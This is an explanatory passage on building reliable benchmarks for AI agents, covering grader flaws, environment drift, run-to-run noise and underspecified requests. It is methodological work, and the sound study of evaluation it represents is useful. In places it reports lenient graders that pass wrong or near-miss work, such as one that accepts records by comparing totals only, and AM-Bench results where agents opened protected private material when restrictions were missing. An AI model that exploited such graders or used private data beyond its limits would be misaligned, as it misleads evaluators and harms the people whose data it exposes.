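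Running a do-nothing agent is an easy way to find graders that pass an empty run, but it doesn't reveal graders that pass nearly finished work. Zhang and colleagues therefore derived four kinds of test case from each reference solution in τ²-bench: the solution itself, an empty run, near-misses that omit a step or change a value slightly, and harmless variants that, for example, add an extra lookup. The graders judged all of these correctly on 89 of the 146 tasks. On 33 others, they rejected the empty run but accepted at least one near-miss, and they caught only 53% of near-misses on average in those tasks.

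*Agents' Last Exam* used a model to read the graders' code and write results that the graders might misgrade. When run on these results, the real graders for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. One grader gave full marks to a set of financial records in which every transaction belonged to "unknown customer", because it compared only overall totals.

Zhang and colleagues found mostly flaws that made graders too lenient, whereas OpenAI found mostly graders that were too strict. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues used deliberately damaged solutions, which reveal leniency, while OpenAI examined tasks that a strong model kept failing, where overly strict graders are likely to show up. No grader in τ²-bench rejected a harmless variant, but this is weak evidence that graders rarely fail correct solutions, because adding a lookup to the reference solution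 hardly makes it a different approach.

A second expert can test the instruction by solving the task without seeing the reference solution or the grader. If the expert's result differs from the author's, the instruction probably leaves something out. The results may match even if the instruction is incomplete, because two people with the same training may share an unwritten convention that the agent doesn't know. A correct solution also provides only one more correct result and doesn't show which wrong results the grader would accept.

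*OSWorld 2.0* combines several of these checks. A coding agent writes tests for the grader. Two people then independently complete the whole task and check that the instruction is sufficient and that the scoring covers what it asks for. After that, several frontier agents attempt the task, which produces solutions that the author may not have thought of. The developers review each task for two opposite errors:

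- Undeserved credit. If a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, a driving route would pass.
- Rejected work. A rigid check may mark down a correct result because of a harmless difference in formatting.

If the designers can describe the whole range of correct results, they loosen the check to accept all of them. Otherwise, they make the instruction more specific or drop the task. Either change makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic.

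All these checks can miss an error in the tools. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent sends a change to a record, the tool reports success but leaves the record unchanged. The grader treats this reply as evidence that the agent did the work. The benchmark's developers had documented the simplification, but the agent isn't told about it. A careful agent that reads the record again will find its change missing and may send it a second time. The score shows only whether the agent sent the right request, although the instruction was to change the record.

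Bellibatlu and colleagues found that seven of 34 tools in four benchmarks were faulty. Two of the seven were in τ²-bench, where testing the reference solutions could not have exposed the faults because none of the solutions triggers them.

### Audits by language models

Experts often overlook gaps in their own instructions because they already know what they meant. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models each task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings and asked them to find contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks that experts had reviewed several times, the models found 12 flaws that the benchmark's developers confirmed. One instruction asked for molecules in SMILES, a chemical notation, but the grader searched for the drug name "Foscarnet", so an agent that followed the instruction was certain to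 fail.

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, built a similar auditor that can also explore files and read records of agents' runs. Both groups measured how many known problems their auditors found. These problems came from independent experts for BIXBench, a set of biology tasks, and from the maintainers' corrections for Terminal-Bench 2.

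| Auditor | Known problems | Exact matches | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues, best single model | 24 in BIXBench | 54.2% | 79.2% |
| Tu and colleagues, five models together | 24 in BIXBench | 83.3% | 95.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 24 in BIXBench | 62.5% | 79.2% |
| Wang and colleagues | 21 in Terminal-Bench 2 | 66.7% | 81.0% |

The auditors also raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues checked 56 major problems that their auditor had reported in 12 benchmarks and found that 73% were fully right and 91% at least partly right. For 25 problems in SWE-bench Verified, where the auditor had also read agents' runs, the figures were 92% and 96%.

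The same auditor reported major problems in 25.7% of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. False alarms raise this figure and missed problems lower it, so it may be roughly right.

Five models can audit 50 tasks for less than $15, but people still had to sort the 383 findings that the models produced on BIXBench. People and models also miss different things. All five models noticed that one reference solution silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned, which the expert reviewers had missed. In another task, an expert had corrected the ambiguous term "frequency ratio", but none of the models noticed the ambiguity.

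For SWE-Bench Pro, the pipeline's findings matched the engineers' fairly well, with 74% overlap in the categories the pipeline had flagged. But the engineers reported more flaws per task and found low coverage more than twice as often, so a designer who relied on the pipeline alone would probably underestimate false passes.

Judgments are more accurate when the judge has a record of what the agent did. *RealClawBench* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on finished runs with human labels. When the model was given only the agent's final output, it wrongly accepted 21.0% of unfinished tasks and wrongly rejected 64.9% of finished ones. With records of the tools and the automatic checks, these rates fell to 4.2% and 12.3%. Without the screenshots, one of Dong and colleagues' models found 8 wrongly rejected results instead of 14.

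*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a collection drawn from many benchmarks, uses a model to screen tasks. The model must read two to four runs of a task before accepting or rejecting it. The developers chose Gemini 3 Flash partly because, on 74 trial tasks, it never accepted one that the more expensive Claude Opus 4.7 rejected. Gemini was the stricter of the two, but agreement between the models doesn't show that either judged the tasks correctly.

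Models are less reliable when they have to write the grader. Zhang and colleagues built a system that writes graders, and on Terminal-Bench 4.0 these rejected 97% of empty runs but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. A designer who uses such a grader should therefore expect many false failures and test it on several correct solutions.

### Writing the instruction

Most of Bercovich's advice aims to prevent a mismatch. Besides leaving the method to the agent, an instruction should be complete enough that any result that satisfies it also passes the tests, which means A must lie inside B. Bercovich objects to a test that checks for a particular software library when the instruction never asked for it, and to a test that compares file permissions with a fixed pattern when another test already confirms that the right people have access.

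Bercovich also wants instructions to be short, because each extra detail may be ambiguous or not be covered by the tests. This conflicts somewhat with completeness, since the underspecified tasks in SWE-Bench Pro needed longer instructions. The advice works best for hints, repetition and step-by-step guidance, which can be removed without changing which results are acceptable.

Long formatting rules are especially suspect. If an agent fails because it put a dollar sign in a field where the grader accepts only a bare number, the task has measured attention to formatting instead of the skill it was meant to test. For the ledger entry, a designer can avoid this by letting the accounting software enforce the format, as it would in an office.

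The advice is hard to follow, even for its author. One of Bercovich's own tasks was to install Windows XP on a virtual machine, with an administrator account called "tb-admin". To confirm that the account existed, the test searched the disk for an account picture that appears only if certain setup scripts have run. An agent that created the account in another way might have followed the instruction and still failed the test.

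People usually find mismatches like this by reading failed runs. Bercovich recommends running agents on a new task in batches of five and asking, for each failure, whether the task was hard or unfair. If all five agents compute the right invoice total and fail at the same check, the fault is more likely in the check than in the agents.

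## Making one answer follow from the data

A grader may check exactly what the instruction asks for, while the instruction itself allows several answers. Suppose that on 30 June the manager asks for "the total of supplier invoices over 30 days overdue", and the accounts hold three invoices:

| Invoice | Amount | Days overdue on 30 June | Already paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 45 | 0 |
| B | 400 | 30 | 0 |
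| C | 600 | 50 | 200 |

Read strictly, "over 30 days" leaves out B, but plenty of people use the phrase loosely and would include it. For C, the total could include the amount on the invoice or only what the firm still owes. Two competent bookkeepers could therefore report any two of these figures:

| | Full amounts | Payments deducted |
|---|---|---|
| Day 30 does not count | 1,600 | 1,400 |
| Day 30 counts | 2,000 | 1,800 |

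Adding one sentence to the instruction rules out three of the possible answers: "Count an invoice only if its due date is more than 30 days before 30 June, and count only what we still owe on it." That leaves 1,400 as the only answer, and the added sentence does not specify a tool, file or order of work.

### A rule for the answer

The added sentence states a derivation procedure, which is a rule that fixes how the expected answer follows from the task's data. If D stands for the data and f for the rule, the expected answer is

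a\* = f(D)

The rule is deterministic if the same data always give the same answer. A prescribed tool sequence is only one way to compute f(D), and any other method that applies the rule also gives 1,400.

Rules and prescribed steps are easy to confuse because both can be written as instructions. A sentence belongs to the rule if ignoring it can change the answer. "Deduct part payments, then add up what is left" is part of the rule, since an agent that skips the deduction gets a different total. The order in "Open the ledger before the scans" doesn't affect the total, so that sentence is a prescribed step. Designers can use this test to decide which sentences of an instruction to keep, much as NIBench did when it removed the protocol.

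A task can have one exact answer even if it doesn't tell the agent how to find it. In *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an agent controls a robot arm in a simulated laboratory and has to find, for example, the strength of gravity at its bench or the concentration of an acid. The task card gives the goal and the rules but no procedure. A program draws the hidden physical values before the run, so the grader can compute the right answer exactly.

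The researchers also gave three agents a handout with the method and formulas for five of the tasks, but their success rates stayed at 20%, 0% and 0%. When software carried out every physical operation for the agents, without the handout, the rates rose to 90%, 80% and 70%. These figures are rough, since they appear to come from two runs per task, but the agents' main difficulty was clearly handling the apparatus, not choosing a method.

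### What the rule has to settle

Eight points cause most of the trouble in tasks that end in a figure or a list.

| Point | In the invoice task |
|---|---|
| As-of date | Overdue on which day? |
| Inclusion | Do disputed invoices count? |
| Boundary cases | Does an invoice exactly 30 days overdue count? |
| Ties | After the part payment, the firm owes 400 on both B and C. Which comes first in a list by amount? |
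| Missing data | What should the agent do with an invoice that has no due date? |
| Units | Pounds or euros? With or without tax? |
| Rounding | Round each converted invoice, or only the total? |
| Tolerance | How far may the agent's figure be from the expected one? |

Some of these matter only when a grader compares exact figures. Two euro invoices that each convert to £10.345 add up to £20.70 if the bookkeeper rounds each one up to the nearest penny, but £20.69 if the bookkeeper rounds only the total. Units can matter much more. A task in *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of scientific data analysis, involves one catalyst that lasted 64.1 seconds and another that lasted 549.0 hours. The ratio of these times is about 30,833, but an agent that overlooked the units would get 8.6.

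A tolerance has to be narrower than the gap between the right answer and the nearest wrong one. The total without the deduction, 1,600, is about 14% above 1,400, so a grader with a 15% tolerance would pass an agent that forgot the part payment. Ledger amounts need no tolerance beyond differences in number formatting.

No manager would write an email that covers all eight points. The designer can put some of them where a real employee would find them, such as in the firm's accounting policy in a shared folder. The data and the policy still determine one answer, and the task also tests whether the agent looks for the policy.

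Designers can also change the data instead of the wording. If B were 25 days overdue, it would not count as "over 30 days" under any reading, and the instruction could stay short. But the task would then lack a boundary case, and boundary cases are common in real ledgers.

A short program can check that a task has only one answer by computing the answer under every combination of plausible readings. Two open yes-or-no choices give four combinations, and eight choices give 256. If the answers differ, the designer still has an ambiguity to resolve.

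### Freezing the environment

Even a clear rule can give a different answer when the data change. If the instruction said "today" instead of "30 June", then on 1 July B would be 31 days overdue and the correct total would rise from 1,400 to 1,800. A grader that still expected 1,400 would fail every agent that did the task correctly.

*STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu et al., 2026) sets out criteria to prevent this. Its 40 tasks use real computer applications, including mail, calendar, reminders and notes. Setup must produce the same starting state every time. A task must not depend on the real clock, live data services or anything else that changes, unless the designers replace it with a stand-in or fill it with fixed data. The success condition must be "singular, explicit, and unambiguous", although more than one end state may satisfy it.

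An AI agent writes each task, and a second agent checks it by building the environment twice from a clean start and comparing the two. It compares files by hashes of their contents. For reminders and notes, it compares only names and titles, so it would miss a note whose text had changed. For the calendar, it compares the 30 days from the real current date, so the result depends on when the check is run. One task concerns a briefing for 4 May 2026, and a check run in June would no longer include that day.

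Baseline timings can also drift. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) describes a test in which agents speed up slow software. The researchers timed the slow version and a reference version three times before any agent ran, and used the averages in all 1,755 trials so that every agent had the same target. If the test machine had slowed down partway through, the later agents would have looked worse than they were. Fresh timings for each batch would have corrected for that, but agents in different batches would then have faced different targets.

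### Frozen and live environments

Designers disagree about how much of an environment to freeze, because real work takes place in a changing world. Liang and colleagues object to benchmarks that replace a calendar with a calendar file, since an agent that only writes a file never encounters a missing permission or a tool that rejects a request. To test this, they rewrote their tasks so that two models only had to describe the changes they would make, and the models' average scores rose by 6.9 and 4.8 points.

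They conclude that grading descriptions overstates what agents can do. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the seven of the 80 comparisons that involved a failure of execution account for more than the whole net difference. Those seven gained 77 points each on average. Each condition was apparently run only once, so some of these failures may have been bad luck. The tasks use real software but start from a fixed state, so the result doesn't cover live data.

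A task that relies on a live service can break when the service changes. One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench was to download a video from YouTube. Terminal-Bench (2025) explains that the site kept changing its defences against bots, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next. For version 2.0, the developers fixed the software environment of every task in advance. The tasks still had internet access, and Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that nine had to be repaired because an external resource they relied on had changed.

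In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks, including faulty instructions, faulty graders and drift. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed (rank correlation of 0.958). A firm could still have used the old scores to choose an agent, but not to predict how often it would succeed.

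Frozen environments can't show whether an agent copes with changes to a website, such as a redesigned login page. A firm that wants to know this needs a live test. The test can still have one correct answer if the grader applies the rule to the data the agent saw. For the invoices, the grader would save the accounts at the time of the run, read the date, and compute 1,400 or 1,800 accordingly. This works only if a program can apply the rule and has access to the same data. Difficulty may also vary from week to week, so the firm should run the agents it wants to compare at the same time.

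Terminal-Bench now treats changes to the benchmark as normal and uses version numbers to show which results are still comparable. In version 4.0, the version number has three parts. When the first part changes, for example because the tasks or time limits have changed, users must rerun their agents. When the second changes, they only need to regrade the stored runs, and when the third changes, the old results remain valid.

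### What still varies between runs

Even if the designers have fixed the data, the clock and the rule, an agent may report 1,400 in the morning and 1,600 in the afternoon. The difference can come from the model's randomness, a simulated user, the computers that run the test, or a grader that is also a model.

Models usually pick each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures, running each combination ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 task attempts in all. The best and worst of ten runs with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Two attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of the text, and this small early difference then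 led to a different solution.

Scores varied about as much as before when the temperature was set to 0, which in theory makes a model always choose the most likely continuation. Rounding errors and the way servers process requests in batches still produced differences. Setting the temperature to 0 could also lower scores. In one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0.

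An accidental experiment in *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, had similar results. A simulated user comments on the agent's work only after a first attempt fails, so first attempts should have the same outcomes with or without the user. But at temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail. On one project, the pass rate went from 30% to 0%.

The simulated user also adds variation, because it is a model too and may mention a detail in one run but leave it out in the next. Model graders add some more, though perhaps not much. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of the model GLM-5.1 under the same conditions on each of 32 combinations of a coding scenario and a type of user. In 16 of these combinations, the agent passed the formal check of its final state in some runs and failed it in others. These checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall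 score, and the graders' scores accounted for less. The graders' share also includes differences in the work they graded, so evaluators would have to grade the same run several times to isolate the variation that comes from the graders.

A model's score on a single task can vary widely between runs. On an expense-reimbursement task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which is similar to the invoice job, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Doubao model scored 0.10 in all three runs, which suggests a consistent mistake rather than chance.

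### How many runs and how many tasks

Evaluators can estimate how far chance may have moved a score. With n tasks and K runs of each,

standard error = √((B + W/K) / n)

B is the variance between tasks, which is large when an agent does some tasks easily and almost always fails others. W is the average variance between runs of the same task. The standard error is roughly the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate the agent would achieve over infinitely many similar tasks.

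If the variance between tasks is B = 0.15 and the variance between runs of the same task is W = 0.10, running 100 tasks once each gives a standard error of √(0.25/100) = 0.050, or 5 percentage points. Running each task five times reduces it to √(0.17/100) = 0.041. More runs per task can't reduce it below about 0.039, because repetition reduces only the contribution from W. Using the same 500 runs on 500 different tasks would reduce it to 0.022.

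New tasks are therefore more useful than repeated runs, but they also cost more. An accepted task in *STAGE-Claw* cost $35 to $40 and took one to two hours to build, even though agents did most of the work. A run cost between $0.17 and $6.55. The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws, so evaluators would learn much less from a hundred tasks built from one template than the formula suggests.

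For tasks with a pass-or-fail grade, evaluators can get both variances from two pass rates. Let P be the average pass rate and let pass^2 be the chance that two runs of a task both succeed. Then

W = P − pass^2

B = pass^2 − P²

The figures in the example fit an agent that passes half its runs and passes twice in a row on 40% of tasks. Two runs of the same task have different outcomes with probability 2W, which is 20% for this agent. In *WatchPoint*, the outcomes differed 11.5% of the time, so W was about 0.06.

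When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of B cancels out because both face the same hard tasks. Noise between runs then becomes the main obstacle to telling the agents apart. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs per task, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. A single run is therefore weak evidence that a new harness improves scores by two points.

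### Noise that repetition does not remove

The formula covers only errors that average out. A slow server or a tight memory limit shifts every result in the same direction, so repeating the test on the same machines reduces the random error but leaves this bias.

These effects can be larger than the differences between leading models. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed the time and memory limits from Terminal-Bench 2, and pass rates rose by about 5 to 10 percentage points, mostly because of a few tasks that had kept timing out. The paper also found that running several tasks at once slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs, which left the agents less time to work. Anthropic compared six hardware settings on the same benchmark and found a gap of 6 points between the most and least generous, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding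 Evaluations* (2026).

No resource or time limit is obviously neutral. In Anthropic's experiment, giving agents up to three times the specified resources mainly prevented spurious crashes, while giving them more than that let them solve tasks they could not solve before. Terminal-Bench 4.0 now gives every task eight hours, and its developers say that frontier models rarely or never run out of time. This removes a source of noise but makes the score less informative for an employer who needs an answer within the hour.

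Evaluators must also decide what to do with runs that crash. A November paper with the same title as Buchanan and colleagues' audit, *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), excludes trials that ended in an infrastructure error, about 27% of the total. This is reasonable if crashes are random, but if long runs crash more often, the remaining trials will contain too many short ones. The paper keeps runs that hit the time limit and grades the work done by then, and 11.8% of those runs passed.

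### Stable and unstable results

A firm that runs the invoice report every month wants twelve correct reports in a row. If the agent has a 97% chance of getting each report right, independently of the others, it has only a 69% chance of a year without an error (0.97¹²).

The measure for this is pass^k, here with k = 12. Evaluators could raise each task's observed pass rate to the power k, but with few runs this gives too high a figure on average. Bjarnason and colleagues instead count combinations. If an agent succeeded in c of its m runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

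C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs out of a. With eight successes in ten runs and k = 5, this is 56/252, or 22%. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over all tasks.

In the reported results for one harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts. Devstral-2, a stronger model, solved 63.5% on an average attempt and 49.1% on all five. It was more consistent, but it still failed at least once on about half of the tasks.

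*StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu et al., 2026) applies the idea to structural engineering. Its agents build computer models of frames, beams and trusses, analyse them and write reports. A trial succeeds only if every required check passes, including a comparison of the calculated forces and movements with stored results from the same analysis program. Each agent attempts each task three times. Three successes count as a stable success, one or two as an unstable result, and none as a stable failure. Some of the results on the 50 standard tasks follow.

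| Model | Average success | Success in all three trials |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 89.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86.7% | 78.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 50.0% | 18.0% |
| All nine models | 82.9% | 67.3% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.8 on average but was less consistent, so a firm that can't check every result might prefer Claude. Consistency also varied with the kind of task. On tasks with missing or contradictory information, the nine models averaged almost the same as on standard tasks (82.6%) but succeeded in all three attempts more often (72.4%).

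Qin and colleagues leave out pass@3 because it rewards retrying, while an engineer would normally use the first result. That is right for their purpose. When results are easy to check, as with a program that either runs or doesn't, pass@3 would be closer to how people work.

However, three trials are weak evidence about any single task. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time has a 51% chance of succeeding three times in a row, so "stable" describes only the observed results.

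### When experts disagree about the answer

All of this assumes that designers can state a rule that experts would accept. In much expert work, though, competent people choose different rules and get different answers. The best-known evidence is from brain imaging, where Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues had 70 teams analyse the same data for *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (2020). *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* describes how the teams received scans of 108 people who had made risky decisions, and answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region showed significant activity.

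No two teams used the same workflow, and their answers varied considerably. A benchmark that used one team's answers as its reference would have marked many competent analysts' answers wrong.

Some teams reached different verdicts even though their intermediate statistical maps of the brain were very similar. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined results across teams, they found significant agreement about which regions were active. Part of the disagreement therefore arose when teams turned a graded measurement into a yes or a no. Invoice B has the same problem on a small scale, since a difference of one day determines whether 400 is added to the total. A benchmark could reduce this problem by grading the map instead of the verdict.

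It is also unclear how much of the variation was legitimate. Kummerfeld and Jones (2023), in *One data set, many analysts*, identify three avoidable pitfalls that contributed to the spread of results in studies of this kind. If they are right, some of the answers were worse than others. But better practice and fewer options probably wouldn't remove all the variation. *Reproducibility of findings in modern PET neuroimaging* reports that choices of method changed the findings even in a simulated dataset that left analysts few options.

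Designers can state the disputed choices in the instruction, as NIBench did. The task then has one correct answer, but the agent no longer makes those choices, and making them well may take more expertise than any other part of the job. Designers who want to test that skill have to accept more than one result.

**Tolerances.** When the answer is a measured quantity with a true value, two careful people will get slightly different numbers, and a reference solution can show how much they might differ. In *EmbodiedLab*, the reference solution reads the same instruments as the agent and does not know the hidden values. *EmbodiedLab* sets each tolerance as tightly as the instruments allow, between 0.2% and 5% for most tasks, and the reference solution's largest error was typically about a quarter of the tolerance. The tolerances are also tight enough that the best fixed guess falls within them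 in only 4% of cases on average.

When Gao and colleagues made every tolerance ten times as wide, the average success rate on the measuring tasks rose only from 19.3% to 20.7%, and the ranking of the agents stayed the same. Most failed runs had answers that were far off or had failed for some other reason. Widening the tolerances is a useful check for any benchmark with numerical answers, since a large jump in the success rate would mean that the score depended on an arbitrary choice. The result doesn't resolve the objection from brain imaging, though, because each of these measuring tasks has a true value that everyone would accept.

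**Several accepted answers.** A designer who can list the defensible readings can accept the answer that follows from each. For the invoices, that would mean accepting all four totals, but then an agent that overlooked the part payment would report 1,600 and pass. The task should therefore require the agent to state its reading, and the grader should accept only the total that follows from it. An agent that reports 1,600 and says it deducted payments would then fail.

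If there are too many good answers to list, the grader can measure quality instead. In five *EmbodiedLab* tasks, the agent must get the best result the equipment allows. In one, it builds a bridge weighing at most 50 grams, and any design passes this part of the grading if it carries at least 90% as much load as the strongest bridge the researchers could find. This works when everyone agrees on what makes one answer better than another, as they do for a bridge's strength but not for a diagnosis.

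**Expert rubrics.** *SciWorkBench* is meant for work in which the reasoning matters as much as the result. Its tasks come from published research or experts' own projects and don't prescribe a method of analysis. Experts write a list of criteria for each task, and a model uses it to grade the agent's work. Fair tasks of this kind are hard to write, and only 98 of the 647 proposed passed the checks. The best agent averaged 57.4 out of 100.

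The catalyst task shows that grading with a rubric does not remove the need for derivation procedures. The agent must decide which of five explanations for why some catalysts last longer than others best fits a large set of data. Half of the 100 points go to items with one right answer, such as the number of data points in the files or the ratio of 30,833, which must be right to within 0.1%. The instruction leaves the choice of analyses to the agent and does not include the reference results. Unless the accompanying file of required fields includes these figures, an agent that reached the same conclusion through other sound calculations would wrongly lose points.

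The model that applies the rubric is a further source of doubt. It is GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, the same setup as the top-scoring agent, which finished 0.07 points ahead of Claude Opus 5. Zhang and colleagues removed the agents' names from the records, but a model might still favour work in its own style. They acknowledge that they did few repeat runs and that the grader needs more validation. Having experts grade a sample of the same reports would help validate the grader and show how often two experts applying the same rubric give the same mark.

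## Whether unclear requests belong in the test

A designer who spells out the date, the boundary cases and the treatment of part payments writes an instruction that no manager would. The manager's real message was closer to "do the overdue ones again, same as last month". Reducing ambiguity therefore seems to reduce ecological validity.

### The argument for keeping requests unclear

The case against cleaning up requests has three premises and a conclusion:

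1. Real requests often leave out something the work depends on.
2. These gaps affect whether an agent succeeds.
3. A lifelike test should share the features of real work that affect success.
4. So a designer who fills the gaps makes the test less lifelike.

The best evidence that real requests are incomplete comes from programming. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from developers' sessions with coding agents with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. Of the developers' requests, 88% contained only the problem or the wanted feature, sometimes with a minor extra such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Part of the difference is deliberate, since annotators filtered underspecified issues out of SWE-bench Verified by hand (*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, 2026).

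A bare request can still be clear. If a developer writes that a program crashes on empty input and asks the agent to fix it, anyone who can run the program will know roughly what to do. The count also covers only opening messages, and developers can add details later. The share of unclear requests is probably well below 88%.

To see whether the gaps matter, Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to resemble the developers' requests and kept the original tests. The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 6.4 percentage points across seven models. Casual wording alone made no consistent difference. For bug fixes, leaving out the behaviour the user wanted lowered the scores of the four models tested by about 8 points, while leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and minor extras lowered them by 1.8 points in total. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place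 to second, but its half-point lead over the next model is within the variation between runs.

The agents in this experiment could not ask for clarification, and the tests still checked for behaviour that the shortened requests left out, so some of the 6.4-point drop may come from false fails.

The third premise is the weakest. When a request at work leaves something out, the manager can answer questions, look over a draft or send it back. A test that omits the same information and provides no manager resembles work less than a test that supplies the information. The argument therefore supports including unclear requests only if the agent can resolve them in the ways a person would.

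### An exact standard behind a vague request

A request can be unclear even though the standard of success is exact. Part of the rule for the invoice total can be in the firm's accounting policy or known to the manager, as long as the agent can obtain it. Competent readers may disagree about what counts as success after reading only the instruction, but they must agree once they know everything the agent could have found out.

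An agent can deal with missing information in a request by looking for it, asking for it or declining to guess. Suppose invoice C, on which the firm still owes 400, comes from Harlow, the supplier it has a dispute with.

| Missing from the request | What the agent can do | What the grader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an invoice exactly 30 days overdue counts | Read the accounting policy in the shared folder | A total of 1,400 |
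| Whether to leave Harlow out | Ask the manager, who says yes | A total of 1,000 |
| The amount on an unreadable scan, while the manager is away | Report that the total is incomplete | An email that names the scan, and no ledger entry |

If the grader accepted only 1,000 and the agent had no way to learn about Harlow, a good bookkeeper would fail too.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 programming and database tasks that meet this condition. Annotators took complete tasks and created three to five gaps in each. In one task, the agent must find the number of "quick pit stops" but isn't told how short a stop must be to count as quick. Every gap has one fixed answer, which the agent can get only by asking. A language model compares each question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if one matches, or "irrelevant question" if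 none does. Because it can return only these responses, it adds less variance than an ordinary simulated user.

Trinh and colleagues admit a task only if it passes two checks. Reference models must pass no more than 5% of the time when they can't ask questions, so guessing doesn't work. At least one model must pass close to 90% of the time when given all the missing information, so those gaps are the main obstacle.

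Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it had all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for it. On the programming tasks, no model scored above 9.4% when it had to ask. Claude still resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, so it often noticed that information was missing. An agent that resolves each of four gaps with that probability, independently, will resolve all four in about 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts on about 36% of tasks. Much of the fall in scores therefore occurs because every task has several essential gaps, probably more than most real requests contain.

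### When the agent cannot recover what is missing

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a set of tasks that fails the condition. In one of them, the agent has to find three time slots for a customer meeting and draft an invitation. The full instruction forbids opening protected profiles and validation packets, and the tool descriptions warn that these contain private material. Another version drops the ban and the warnings, and tells the agent to use any such material "that appears useful". The grader still fails every run that opens it. Agents finished the work in 77.5% of the 2,880 runs where restrictions were missing, but none of those runs passed.

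An agent that followed the instruction in good faith could hardly have passed, so the zero reflects the grading. It still shows that agents seldom avoid sensitive material unless told to, which is useful to know but should be measured separately.

*AM-Bench* has 48 tasks, adapted from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. Each has a fully specified version and six underspecified ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are ambiguous or missing. For example, one task is to count the lines in a file. In the version with an ambiguous goal, the task is to "pick a suitable summary" of the file, and the version with no goal only names the file. Huang and colleagues ran five models in four harnesses, three times on every version, for a total of 20,160 runs.

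An agent succeeds if it produces the required result and takes the required steps (completion) without breaking any of the original restrictions (compliance). It is always judged against the full version of the request.

| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully specified | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
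| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Unclear goals and context mostly stop agents from finishing, but unclear constraints barely affect completion. A grader that checked only the finished work would therefore miss most of the damage unclear constraints cause.

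The ranking of models and harnesses also changes when information is missing.

| | Success, fully specified | Success, average of the six other versions |
|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 82.5% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.9% | 24.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 68.9% | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 19.5% |
| **Harnesses** | | |
| Codex | 81.0% | 22.2% |
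| NanoBot | 79.9% | 16.2% |
| NullClaw | 76.1% | 19.9% |
| OpenClaw | 69.2% | 20.7% |

The averages hide large differences between pairings of model and harness. NanoBot has the lowest average of the four harnesses on the underspecified versions, but GLM-5.3 in NanoBot has the highest score of all 20 pairings, at 30.6%. GPT-5.6 Luna in the same harness scores 4.9%.

The right-hand column is not a good measure of skill at handling unclear requests, because nobody answered the agents' questions. An agent that stopped to ask for the goal usually failed, when it might have passed by guessing. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of the underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other harnesses. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of every run that included a question with the same system's average on the fully specified task. NullClaw then moved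 from 2.3 points behind Codex to 6.4 points ahead. The estimate is generous, since it assumes a complete answer and ignores any rule the agent broke before it asked. Even so, it suggests that which harness scores best can depend on whether agents get answers to their questions.

### Removing information and checking the effect

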